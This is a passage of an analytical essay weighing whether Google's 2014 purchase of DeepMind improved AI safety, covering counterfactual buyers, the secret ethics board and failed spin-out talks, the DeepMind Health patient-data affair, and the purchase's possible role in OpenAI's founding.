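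Independence has the best case on safety of the four alternatives. The founders could have refused military work and appointed an oversight board without anyone's permission. They had at least one sympathetic shareholder in Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worried about AI risk. He writes in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund ended up with about 1% of the company. But a 1% stake would have given him little power against investors who wanted a product, and their demands would have been harder to refuse as the money ran low.

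DeepMind might therefore have stayed independent for only a year or two before selling itself, perhaps to Google. In that case the baseline ends up close to real history, and the purchase in January 2014 changed the date of the sale and possibly its terms. If DeepMind had already beaten Lee Sedol when it sold, it might have got much stronger conditions than it did in 2014.

### Failure, with the staff dispersed

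If DeepMind had run out of money, its researchers would soon have found other jobs. Google paid $650 million for about fifty people, or around $13 million each, close to what it had paid per person for Hinton and his students. Companies that valued researchers so highly would surely have hired many of them individually, and Google was already the strongest employer in the field.

This outcome would have given Google much of DeepMind's skill, but the researchers would have lost the bargaining power they had as a company, because a single researcher negotiating a salary cannot demand an ethics board. Some of the new employees would have shared Legg's worries and raised them inside Google Brain, but without their own laboratory or a founder who could take a complaint to Page. Other DeepMind researchers would have gone to Facebook, Microsoft or universities. DeepMind's safety research would have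 started later and in smaller groups. Its work towards AGI would probably have slowed too, which is a benefit if one thinks the field was moving too fast.

Complete failure seems the least likely of the four, because a company with several interested buyers usually finds one before it collapses. A cheap sale to Google in late 2014, after the founders had lost their leverage, would have had much the same effect.

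### What the weights do to the verdict

The invented example below shows how much the choice among these cases matters. Each score compares the real purchase with one alternative, and is positive if safety did better because Google bought DeepMind and negative if it did worse. One score column covers Google's own conduct, and the other covers DeepMind's safety work, wherever its people would have ended up. The last two columns give the probabilities that two imaginary analysts assign to each case.

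| DeepMind's fate without Google | Google's conduct | DeepMind's safety work | Total | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook buys it | +1 | +5 | +6 | 50% | 15% |
| Musk buys it | +1 | −2 | −1 | 10% | 15% |
| It stays independent | +1 | −6 | −5 | 20% | 55% |
| It fails and the staff disperse | 0 | +2 | +2 | 20% | 15% |

The expected effect is the sum of the totals, each multiplied by its probability. For Analyst A this is (0.50 × 6) − (0.10 × 1) − (0.20 × 5) + (0.20 × 2) = +2.3, so the purchase was good for safety. For Analyst B it is 0.90 − 0.15 − 2.75 + 0.30 = −1.7, so the purchase was bad for safety. The analysts agree about every event in DeepMind's real history and about how good each alternative would have been, and differ only on how likely each alternative was.

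If Analyst A moves probability from Facebook to independence and keeps the other probabilities fixed, the verdict changes sign when Facebook's share falls below about 29%. The scores matter just as much. Someone who expects investors to wear down an independent DeepMind might score that case at −1 instead of −5, which would raise Analyst B's result to +0.5.

Nearly all of the analysts' disagreement comes from DeepMind's own safety work. On Google's conduct alone, both get small positive numbers, +0.80 and +0.85. They are positive because the example has no negative scores in that column, and an analyst who thinks DeepMind's arrival made Google more ambitious about AGI would include some. Still, where DeepMind would have gone probably matters less to judging Google than to judging the purchase as a whole.

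### Was Google the safest home available?

According to Metz and colleagues, Google accepted safety conditions that Facebook refused, and Google could also pay for decades of research. By this reasoning, the founders chose the safest buyer, and they seem to have accepted less money for themselves to do so.

Much of the evidence about other possible buyers comes from people who sold the company or who admire them. Fortune (2026) reports that Mallaby talked to Hassabis for more than 30 hours, interviewed about 100 people around him, and vouched for Hassabis's values at a public event. The research is extensive, but Hassabis has an obvious interest in how readers understand the sale. Musk's claim that Google was the wrong owner comes from a losing bidder and deserves no more trust.

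The reports from January 2014 are better evidence, since neither side yet knew how the purchase would turn out. They confirm that Google accepted an ethics board and that Facebook had been in serious talks. The claim that Facebook refused such a board is not in those reports. It comes from an article by Metz and colleagues almost ten years later. They interviewed more than 80 people, but the founders' side had more reason than Facebook's to volunteer the claim. Zuckerberg neither confirmed nor denied it in his 2024 remarks.

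The founders' choice of Google is also weaker evidence of concern for safety than it seems. Google could offer better access to computing power than Musk, so a scientist with no interest in safety would also have chosen Google over him. Their rejection of Facebook is stronger evidence, because Facebook had computers and apparently offered them more money. But Hassabis also doubted that Zuckerberg understood AI, and a scientist might well accept less money to work for someone who did.

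Hassabis had earlier assured his staff that independence was the safest course. That statement is more believable than most of what the sellers have said since, because it is awkward for them. By his own standard, Google was at best the safest of the companies that wanted to buy DeepMind. He gave up independence, which he thought safer, because he did not believe he could afford it.

### Finding

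Google bought DeepMind and accepted its founders' conditions. Without the purchase, Google would have carried on with Google Brain, and DeepMind would most likely have gone to Facebook, which had the money and had already spent months negotiating. The purchase therefore probably helped DeepMind's safety work, but the negotiations are little evidence of how it affected Google's own conduct. Confidence in the benefit to safety work should be low, because it depends on Zuckerberg having refused the founders' conditions, and there is no document from the time to confirm this. The conclusion would also reverse if DeepMind had a good chance of lasting independence.

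## The safety conditions of the sale and what became of them

Google has never published the safety conditions it accepted when it bought DeepMind. It did not mention them when it confirmed the purchase, and the public learned of the ethics and safety board only through a leak that Efrati reported in The Information. SlashGear's *Google's acquisition of AI startup DeepMind reportedly leads to ethics board plans* added that DeepMind had pushed for the board, which would decide what Google could do with the technology. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* pointed out that nobody outside the two companies knew who would sit on the board or when Google would have to consult it.

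Metz and colleagues, like Perrigo, describe the other condition as a ban on military use, and other accounts say it also covered surveillance. Without the text of the clause, outsiders cannot tell whether it applied to Google Brain's work with DeepMind's methods, how long it was supposed to last, or who could enforce it.

### The Review Agreement

Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, the most detailed account of the contract, appeared five years after the sale. Hodson reported that in the year before the purchase the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior London barristers. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever anyone built it. A person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind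 refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

If Hodson's source described it correctly, the agreement covered only AGI, which DeepMind had not built. So Google could have put a language model into its search engine without giving the board any say. None of the chatbots that Google withheld before 2023 would have met Hassabis's demanding test for AGI, so the agreement would not have applied to them.

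SlashGear described broader powers for the board, and so did Tallinn, the early investor, in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* about three years after the sale. Tallinn spoke of a neutral board to oversee and advise on DeepMind's future work. But a board that includes all three founders of the company it oversees is hardly neutral. It looks more like a way for the founders to keep control after selling, which protects the public only if the founders can be trusted.

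Tallinn's remarks are more useful as evidence of motive. He said Google's offer was not the best one financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board. He said this almost seven years before Metz and colleagues reported that Facebook had refused the founders' conditions. He also said he did not know the details of the negotiations, so he may have been repeating what the founders told him. Still, his account makes it somewhat more likely that the founders gave up some money to get the board.

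### The meeting at SpaceX

The board's only known meeting took place in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. According to Mallaby's book, Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, attended and heard DeepMind's plans. Before the end of the year both were backing OpenAI, and Hassabis felt they had used what they heard to double-cross him.

The meeting failed because of who attended. In 2015 very few people outside the big laboratories took AGI seriously enough to be useful overseers, and some of those who did wanted to build it themselves or fund someone else to build it. They could understand DeepMind's plans, but they could also use them in their own AGI efforts. DeepMind could have invited people with no stake in the field, but they would have needed a lot of teaching before they could question its plans.

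DeepMind seems to have moved towards that second kind of member. In January 2016, about five months after the SpaceX meeting, The Guardian asked Hassabis whether he would release any information about the board. He said it was internal and confidential, but that it had convened and was "progressing very well". For the moment, he said, it was mostly meant to educate its members. A spokesperson later said it was crucial to bring in independent experts from outside AI.

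This cheerful answer is hard to reconcile with Mallaby's account. Perhaps a purely internal board had replaced the group that met at SpaceX, or perhaps Hassabis did not want to tell a press conference that the first attempt had collapsed. He also said there had been nothing major enough to announce. He had good reason to make the board sound important, so this is good evidence that it had decided nothing major in its first two years.

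DeepMind continued to refuse to name the board's members, describe what they discussed, or confirm that the board had formally met. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the company's silence. He said that the board was meant for long-term questions, so doing it well probably mattered more than doing it quickly, and that he could not think of another small company that had obtained such a mechanism from a large buyer. That is a fair defence of slowness, but it doesn't explain why the names had to be secret. At the time, Lucid.AI, a small Texan company, had a six-person ethics board whose members were publicly named.

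Secrecy also weakened the board. Because its members were not publicly known, they could not resign in public protest, and journalists could not ask them whether Google listened.

### The spin-out talks

DeepMind's leaders began looking for something stronger in 2015, the year Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet. Most of what is known about these talks comes from Mallaby, who had long access to Hassabis, so his account probably favours DeepMind's side.

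The plan was to put DeepMind under a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If each company's members voted together, either side would need two of the three independents to reach a majority of five. Alphabet would therefore have lost automatic control over a company it owned, and the choice of independents would have mattered more than any other term. The SpaceX meeting had already shown how hard that choice was.

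By 2016 the two sides had a term sheet, which lists a deal's main terms before lawyers write the contract and usually leaves either side free to walk away. Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive the year before, objected that AI was central to Google. From his position this was reasonable, since no chief executive would happily hand the technology he expected to run his main products to a board that could outvote him. But DeepMind's leaders wanted independence for much the same reason. As AI came to look more important, their argument for outside control grew stronger and Google became less willing to allow it.

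Hoffman pledged $1 billion to support DeepMind's leaders if they left. Hodson reports that DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, even after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million. A breakaway laboratory with the same costs and no work from Alphabet would have lost £336 million a year, or about $430 million at the exchange rate of the time, so Hoffman's pledge would have lasted a little over two years. The laboratory would also have had to replace Google's computers and leave behind whatever Google owned.

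The threat to leave still gave DeepMind some leverage. Many employees felt closer to Hassabis than to Google, according to Hodson, and Google preferred having them work for it indirectly to losing them to Facebook or Apple. But the founders and early staff could not yet leave with all their money from the sale. Hodson puts Hassabis's stock at around £100 million, and a source told him that Alphabet had extended the founders' wait by two years.

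In 2017 DeepMind's leaders told the whole company about the planned separation at a gathering in Aviemore, Scotland, although they had no binding agreement with Google at the time. People seldom announce a plan to hundreds of employees if they expect it to fail, so the leaders were probably sincere about wanting the separation and too optimistic about getting it.

A second term sheet followed in 2018, with $15 billion for DeepMind over ten years. The annual amount, $1.5 billion, was about three and a half times the shortfall that a breakaway DeepMind would have faced in 2017. The total was 50 percent more than Mallaby's estimate of what Google spent on DeepMind's research in the decade after the sale. A sum that large suggests that control was a bigger obstacle than cost. But if Alphabet was to supply the money, DeepMind would still have depended on it whatever the board's rules, because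 an owner that dislikes a board's decisions can delay payments.

Google called off the talks about DeepMind's autonomy in 2021. According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), DeepMind's founders had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure like those non-profit groups use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Hassabis told staff on a video call in April that the effort was over. He added that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

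Alphabet representatives would have held three of the nine seats on the proposed board. Instead, after six years of talks, Google had a majority on the body meant to check its use of DeepMind's work. Such a board can still be useful, because executives may take a risk more seriously if they have to discuss it formally, but it can't protect anyone from a decision those executives want to make.

It is also doubtful that a successful spin-out would have made Google safer. The plan was designed to protect DeepMind's technology from Google. Google would have kept Google Brain, which had no such board, and would have had good reason to rely on it more. DeepMind's leaders would have had less say in Google's products than they had as employees. That may have been a good trade for anyone who fears AGI more than chatbots, because the plan's protections would have mattered most if DeepMind built AGI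 first.

### DeepMind Health

Google's resistance can explain why the board and the spin-out failed. It explains much less about DeepMind Health, a division that Suleyman set up in February 2016, because he was free to design its oversight.

The work had begun the previous summer, when doctors at the Royal Free, a National Health Service (NHS) trust in London, approached DeepMind about acute kidney injury, which is sudden kidney damage with few early symptoms. Laboratories can detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, but a busy doctor may not see the result for hours. DeepMind built Streams, an app that applied a standard NHS formula to each test result and sent an alert to a clinician's phone. Streams did not use AI, as the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) noted in its second report.

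DeepMind received records on about 1.6 million patients to build and test Streams, under an agreement of 30 September 2015. National Law Review's *ICO Rules UK Hospital-DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply* (2017) notes that the hospital signed the agreement with Google UK Limited, an affiliate of DeepMind. Neither side publicised the work. Hodson revealed the scale of the transfer in New Scientist in spring 2016, and the campaign group medConfidential complained to the regulator. DeepMind and the hospital rewrote their agreement that November.

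In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the hospital had broken the law. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) says that patients were not properly told about the test and would not reasonably have expected it. The commissioner's letter, as described by Digital Health, gives the example of an emergency department patient, who would not expect an outside company to use their records to test an app. She also found the number of records excessive. The hospital had to establish a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effect on privacy and pay for an audit. The regulator imposed no fine, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017).

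The regulator ruled against the hospital because the law made the hospital responsible for the data and treated DeepMind as a contractor following instructions. DeepMind still admitted mistakes. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote that they had underestimated the rules on patient data in their determination to achieve a quick impact: "We got that wrong, and we need to do better." They also said that the regulator had raised no concern about the security of the data, and that nurses reported saving up to two hours a day.

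The harm was therefore modest, and the apology was better than most companies manage. But DeepMind's founders had asked Google for a special board because they believed technologists should not be left to judge their own work. A year and a half after the sale, DeepMind was collecting medical records under a contract that its own managers later admitted lacked detail. This happened because people at DeepMind were hasty and trusted their own good intentions, which would be much more dangerous in a company close to AGI.

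DeepMind Health also had a panel of nine independent reviewers, among them the editor of the medical journal The Lancet. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* presents the panel as a result of the Royal Free affair, while Suleyman and King say they invited the reviewers long before any criticism. Suleyman and King are right about the order, since DeepMind announced the panel in February 2016 and the New Scientist article came out that spring, but "long before" overstates a gap of a few months at most. The panel first met in June, after the story had broken.

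The panel was much more open than the secret board. Its former chair, Huppert, explains in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that members signed no confidentiality agreements, could look at anything except patients' own data, and had a budget to hire experts of their choice. They paid a security firm to inspect everything from the app's code to the data centre, and published the firm's report, including the faults it found. They also commissioned a legal opinion on the Royal Free agreement, which found that DeepMind itself had not broken the law. Huppert says they would have published the opinion whatever it concluded.

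The panel had no power to stop anything. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than oversight, and that Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a company's non-executive directors. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Huppert answered that its freedom to speak publicly made the panel more radical than Bracken had expected.

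Members were free to speak because they had signed no confidentiality agreements, but for the same reason, Huppert writes, DeepMind could not tell them what was happening at Alphabet. This left them badly placed to oversee the most important decision, which was to move the Streams team to Google. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced the move on 13 November 2018. Hodson cites documents showing that the partner hospitals had three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that nobody would ever link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind replied that the contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent, and that Google could not use the data for its other products.

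The panel ended when DeepMind Health did. Five months earlier, King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, had praised its members for challenges that "make us better". DeepMind now said the panel was too focused on Britain for an international business. That was a reason to add foreign members rather than dissolve the panel, and Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* says that Google discussed restructuring it first. According to Huppert, neither Google's health division nor DeepMind's remaining health researchers adopted an equivalent panel.

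Huppert calls the panel an excellent experiment with mixed results, and credits it with changing how DeepMind Health involved patients and gathered clinical evidence. He has a stake in that view, but the published audits support it. The panel shows that DeepMind's leaders were willing to accept more scrutiny than most technology companies do, as long as they kept control of decisions. They were unwilling or unable to preserve that scrutiny when Google took over the work.

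### Hassabis's case for personal influence

Suleyman had run the health work, and Mallaby describes him as the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board. DeepMind placed him on leave in August 2019, according to a Bloomberg report on Fortune's site, and announced his departure later that year. He was gone before the talks with Google ended, but the timing alone does not show that they had anything to do with his leaving.

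Hassabis now argues that safety "isn't about governance structures" (quoted in Mallaby). He puts more faith in having people who care about safety in senior positions, where they can influence decisions as they come up.

His experience gives him some grounds for this. The outsiders at SpaceX became his rivals, and six years of work on a legal structure produced nothing. Events at OpenAI also support him. In November 2023 the board of its non-profit parent, which had full legal power over the company, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but took him back within days when employees threatened to leave. A board that meets a few times a year also depends on managers for information and doesn't see the hundreds of small decisions a chief executive takes part in.

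Critics reply that trust in Hassabis has replaced every enforceable promise. The military clause is gone, the health panel has closed, and Google executives became the majority on the ethics board. Huppert made a similar point about powerful companies in general, arguing that even someone sure that the present leaders are benevolent cannot know whether their successors will be.

The critics have the stronger argument. Hassabis tried to get formal protections for roughly eight years, from the negotiations of 2013 to the end of the talks in 2021, and he came to favor personal influence after Google had refused them. He could still be right, but a person in his position would find that conclusion comfortable. His influence has also proved less durable than a contract should be. Since he stepped down in August 2026, any restraint that depended on his running the laboratory has depended on Kavukcuoglu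 and Pichai.

Personal influence is also very hard to check. The public can't tell whether Hassabis quietly talked Pichai out of a dangerous release or never tried. Anyone who credits him with such conversations needs some evidence that they happened.

### Whether the conditions changed a decision at Google

One possible effect of the sale conditions is DeepMind's separation from the rest of Google, which lasted until 2023. Hodson wrote that Google had not interfered much by 2019, and reported that the sale terms prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. But Google had other reasons to leave DeepMind alone. Page sympathised with Hassabis, the staff might have left, and AlphaGo had brought excellent publicity. Google took over DeepMind's health business when it wanted to, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain. The contract may have delayed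 these steps, though nobody has shown that it did.

A second possibility is that the board stopped a product or a contract. Neither Hodson nor The Guardian reports a case, and Hassabis's answer in January 2016 suggests there had been none by then. How much this silence means depends on how likely such a story was to come out. Hodson spoke to 25 people, and the founders would have gained a lot from telling this one. Suppose an investigator begins with a 30% chance that the board blocked something important, and thinks that such an episode would have become public 60% of the time. Hearing nothing lowers the 30% to about 15%:

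(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.15

The numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds for most reasonable ones. The silence makes an important intervention unlikely without ruling it out.

The conditions could also have worked by deterrence. A Google manager who knew about the military clause might never have proposed a weapons project that used DeepMind's technology, so there would be no record of a refusal. This is the most plausible way for the sale terms to have mattered, and Google's conduct over military contracts is the best place to look for evidence of it.

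### Finding

Google accepted an ethics and safety board and a ban on military use, but did not publish the terms of either. The board has one known meeting and no known decisions, and the spin-out that DeepMind's leaders wanted never happened. Without DeepMind, Google would almost certainly have had no such board in 2014. It would probably have adopted some formal oversight of AI by the end of the decade, since it published its AI Principles in 2018 and briefly appointed an outside advisory council in 2019. On present evidence, the conditions made almost no difference to Google's decisions, though they may have deterred some military work. This conclusion deserves moderate confidence, because the contract is still secret and a successful objection inside Google might have left no public trace.

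Without DeepMind, Google would probably not have taken the Royal Free's records in 2015, and it would not have given nine outsiders the freedom to publish what they found. DeepMind's own conduct made a small net difference, and whether it was for better or worse depends on how one weighs the patients' privacy against a useful app and a short-lived model of oversight. The founders' concern for safety was probably real, since they seem to have accepted less money in exchange for the board and then spent years trying to strengthen it. But it was not strong enough to make them leave when Google refused, even with Hoffman's $1 billion on offer.

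## Whether the purchase led to the founding of OpenAI

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and a group of researchers launched OpenAI in December 2015, almost two years after Google bought DeepMind. If the purchase prompted them to do so, its largest effect on safety may have come through a company Google does not own. The argument has four premises:

1. Musk and Altman feared that Google would control advanced AI.
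2. Their fear came from Google's purchase of DeepMind.
3. Without that fear OpenAI would not have existed, or would have started later or with less money.
4. OpenAI made AI companies release their systems sooner.

### The lawsuit and its documents

Much of the evidence comes from Musk's 2024 lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of betraying its founding mission as a non-profit. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims it covered. The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims continued alongside court-ordered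 mediation. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal update from later in 2026, reports that Musk had asked for permission to appeal early but had not yet filed an appeal.

No court has decided what OpenAI's founders promised, let alone why they founded it. The emails are more useful than the verdict, because the founders wrote them before anyone knew that OpenAI would succeed. But lawyers picked the trial exhibits to argue about OpenAI's non-profit status, so if a motive doesn't appear in them, that is only weak evidence that the founders didn't have it.

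### Fear of Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong. In June Altman sent a fuller plan, with a starting group of seven to ten people and a board of five, and Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

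Altman was asking Musk for help and may have picked the argument most likely to persuade him. His email is therefore better evidence of what he thought Musk feared than of what he feared himself. Musk's own fear is well documented, since he had already tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) says the two men founded OpenAI in large part to develop AGI before Google and Hassabis did.

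### Whether the fear came from the purchase

Altman's first email mentions Google but not DeepMind. Musk brought up DeepMind that November, when he suggested calling the new laboratory "Freemind". According to Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, he wanted a name that conveyed the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The phrase refers to the ring in Tolkien's novels that gives its owner power over everyone else. This is the best evidence from before OpenAI's launch that Musk was thinking of DeepMind in particular.

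The later documents are more dramatic, but they explain OpenAI's behavior better than its founding, because all the messages below were written after the launch and most after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Two years later his associate Shivon Zilis told him that a good future was very unlikely unless someone slowed Hassabis down, and in December 2018 Musk wrote that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* calls Hassabis a huge theme of the trial documents.

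It is also hard to separate fear of DeepMind from fear of the purchase. Musk had invested in DeepMind partly to keep an eye on it, so it worried him before Google owned it. By February 2016 most of DeepMind's resources came from Google, which probably increased his worry. That month he guessed that DeepMind's chance of building a "deep mind" within two or three years was probably above 10%, and said this did not sound crazy given its resources.

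Musk gave a different explanation in court. Fortune (2026) reports that he traced the whole story of OpenAI to an insult from Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to intelligent machines. That quarrel has been dated to both 2013 and July 2015, and neither date supports the argument that the purchase led to OpenAI's founding. Google had not yet bought DeepMind in 2013, and Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan by July 2015.

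The dates also make it hard to trace OpenAI to the SpaceX board meeting, which Mallaby says Musk used to double-cross Hassabis. The meeting came nearly three months after Altman's first email, so what Musk heard there may have made OpenAI seem more urgent, but it can't have given him the idea. If anything, the timing makes his conduct look worse because, unless he had told Hassabis about Altman's plan, he listened to a confidential briefing as an overseer after agreeing to help set up a rival.

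Google Brain alone could have frightened OpenAI's founders. Ilya Sutskever had worked at Google before he co-founded OpenAI, and in July 2017 he sent Musk an estimate of how many graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, each laboratory had. He wrote that Google Brain had about 100,000, Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000, and DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo. Sutskever thought computing power limited progress in AI, and by that measure Google Brain was the laboratory to fear. He wrote this a year and a half after OpenAI's launch, so it is only indirect evidence of what worried anyone in 2015. But Altman's original argument would have applied equally to a Google that had only Google Brain.

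### Whether OpenAI would have existed anyway

Altman had his own reasons to start an AI laboratory. A commenter on the email archive points out that he and Musk had both read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AGI, and that Altman published blog posts on AGI in 2015. This shows a route to OpenAI that owed little to DeepMind, although it all came after the purchase and so does not show that Altman was interested earlier. Another commenter suspects that Musk would have found another reason without his complaint about Page, because people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing themselves. That is speculative, but it fits Musk's later behaviour.

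The researchers had their own motives too, and they accepted much less money than they could have earned elsewhere. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in February 2016 that OpenAI first offered the founding team salaries of $175,000, then raised them by $100,000 the day after the launch. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely, which evidently appealed to people. Sutskever was less attached to openness. He told Musk in January 2016 that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". If openness helped with recruitment, researchers must have wanted it, and they could have wanted it without DeepMind.

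Musk's support is harder to replace. Fortune (2024), citing OpenAI, reports that he gave the non-profit less than $45 million and that other donors gave more than $90 million, so he supplied under a third of the money. But he also contributed a good deal besides money. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. He offered to call hesitant recruits, and he later asked Nvidia's chief executive for one of the company's first new supercomputers. Without Musk, OpenAI would probably have started smaller and had more trouble hiring. He was also the founder most preoccupied with DeepMind, so the purchase most likely influenced OpenAI's founding through him.

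### If someone else had owned DeepMind

Facebook was the most likely buyer if Google had not bought DeepMind, and Musk would have had reasons to worry about that too. In November 2015 he was already comparing OpenAI's budget with what "Google or Facebook" were spending. In April 2016 a journalist's assistant told Musk's office that Mark Zuckerberg had called Musk's fears of AI "hysterical". Musk replied that no one company or person should control AI, and that he and his colleagues had created OpenAI for this reason. He would surely have disliked Zuckerberg owning DeepMind, and Page would still have had Google Brain. If Facebook had bought DeepMind, OpenAI would probably still have started at about the same time, with Facebook as a second company to beat.

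If Musk had bought DeepMind himself, he would have had no reason to pay for a competitor, but other people might have paid for one. In 2017, when OpenAI's founders discussed turning it into a for-profit company, Musk insisted on more than half the equity and on initial control. Brockman and Sutskever objected that this could give him absolute power over AGI. They said they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", but argued that it would be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. People who thought this way might well have left a DeepMind that Musk controlled, or helped Altman find another backer.

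Musk seems to object much less to a large company controlling AI when it is his own company. In February 2026 his rocket company took over xAI, and on the terms of that purchase the two businesses together were worth roughly $1.25 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Drops Apple From AI Antitrust Suit, Keeps Aiming At OpenAI*.

Musk would have had the least reason to start another AI lab if DeepMind had stayed independent and he had remained a shareholder. He could have put his money into a company whose founders shared his fears about AI. But this depends on DeepMind surviving without a rich owner, which was doubtful.

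### From OpenAI to faster releases

Mallaby writes that AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and that OpenAI hurried its release because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar chatbot. He argues that companies lost their incentive to go slowly once consumers had taken to ChatGPT. Hassabis told him "This is wartime" five months later.

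Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, the rumoured competitor, so it probably would not have existed without OpenAI. Another company would still have released a good chatbot to the public eventually, since the methods were widely known, but it might have taken a year or two longer.

DeepMind may also have pushed OpenAI towards selling products. In January 2018 Musk told his colleagues that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google, and by the end of that year he said it needed billions of dollars a year. He turned to Tesla's AI work instead. In October 2020 Altman defended OpenAI's deal with Microsoft by telling Musk that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions of dollars. A company that takes billions from an investor usually has to sell something. This link is better documented than the link from the purchase to the founding, but Altman was again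 talking to Musk, who was known to fear DeepMind. A laboratory competing only with Google Brain would also have needed expensive computers.

Faster releases had some benefit for safety, because they let governments and the public see what language models could do while the models were still fairly weak. OpenAI's founders also at least said they cared about safety. In November 2015, Altman proposed requiring the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that might endanger humanity. On balance the race was probably harmful, because companies afraid of losing customers have less time to test their models.

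### Cause and blame

If the purchase did lead to OpenAI, DeepMind's founders would have helped cause a race they did not want, but they would deserve little blame for it. When they sold the company in January 2014, they could foresee that Musk would be angry, since he had urged Hassabis not to sell. They could hardly have foreseen that Altman would bring him a proposal sixteen months later, that the two would recruit one of Google's best researchers, or that OpenAI would release a popular chatbot in 2022. Inviting Musk to the safety board was a more foreseeable mistake, although by then he had already accepted Altman's plan.

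OpenAI's founders knew much more about the risk they were taking. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the court documents, warned Musk that publishing AI openly could increase the danger to the world. Musk passed the warning on to his colleagues. That April he told Nvidia's chief executive that he hoped OpenAI was not "paving the road to hell with good intentions". Musk and Altman knew the objection when they made their own choice, and they bear most of the responsibility for the consequences.

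An assessor who wants to know what the purchase changed should still count the effect, whoever is to blame for it. The trouble is that four plausible premises can make a weak argument. Suppose an assessor gives the premises chances of 90%, 50%, 40% and 70%, each on the assumption that the ones before it are true. The chance that all four hold is

0.90 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.70 ≈ 0.13

If OpenAI brought public chatbots forward by two years, the purchase can be expected to have brought them forward by about three months. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the milder possibility that the purchase only made OpenAI richer. But speeding up the whole industry by three months could outweigh everything DeepMind did inside Google.

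The purchase's possible effect on OpenAI's founding is therefore best judged separately. An assessor can give one verdict that assumes OpenAI would have existed anyway, and a second that includes the chance that it would not. Combining them would let a very uncertain guess about what Musk would have done outweigh better evidence about Google. It could also lead the assessor to count the same harm twice, once as OpenAI's haste and again as Google's hurried response to it.

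### Finding

Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly to stop Google from controlling AGI, and OpenAI later set off a race to release chatbots. Without the purchase, Google would still have had Page and a very strong laboratory in Google Brain, and Altman would probably have looked for backers to compete with it. OpenAI would therefore probably have been founded anyway, but the purchase may have brought the launch forward and led Musk to give more, which would have sped up later releases a little. DeepMind almost certainly contributed to Musk's fear, because he said so before the launch. The size of the effect on releases is uncertain, since it depends on what Musk would have done if Google had not owned DeepMind.

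## Google Brain's record on safety and ethics

Google Brain is the closest observable approximation of Google without DeepMind. It had the same owner, the same search business to protect, and many of the managers who would have run Google's AI work if Google had not bought DeepMind. Its record is evidence of whether Google would have built powerful language models anyway, and what it would have done about their dangers.

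### Google's language models

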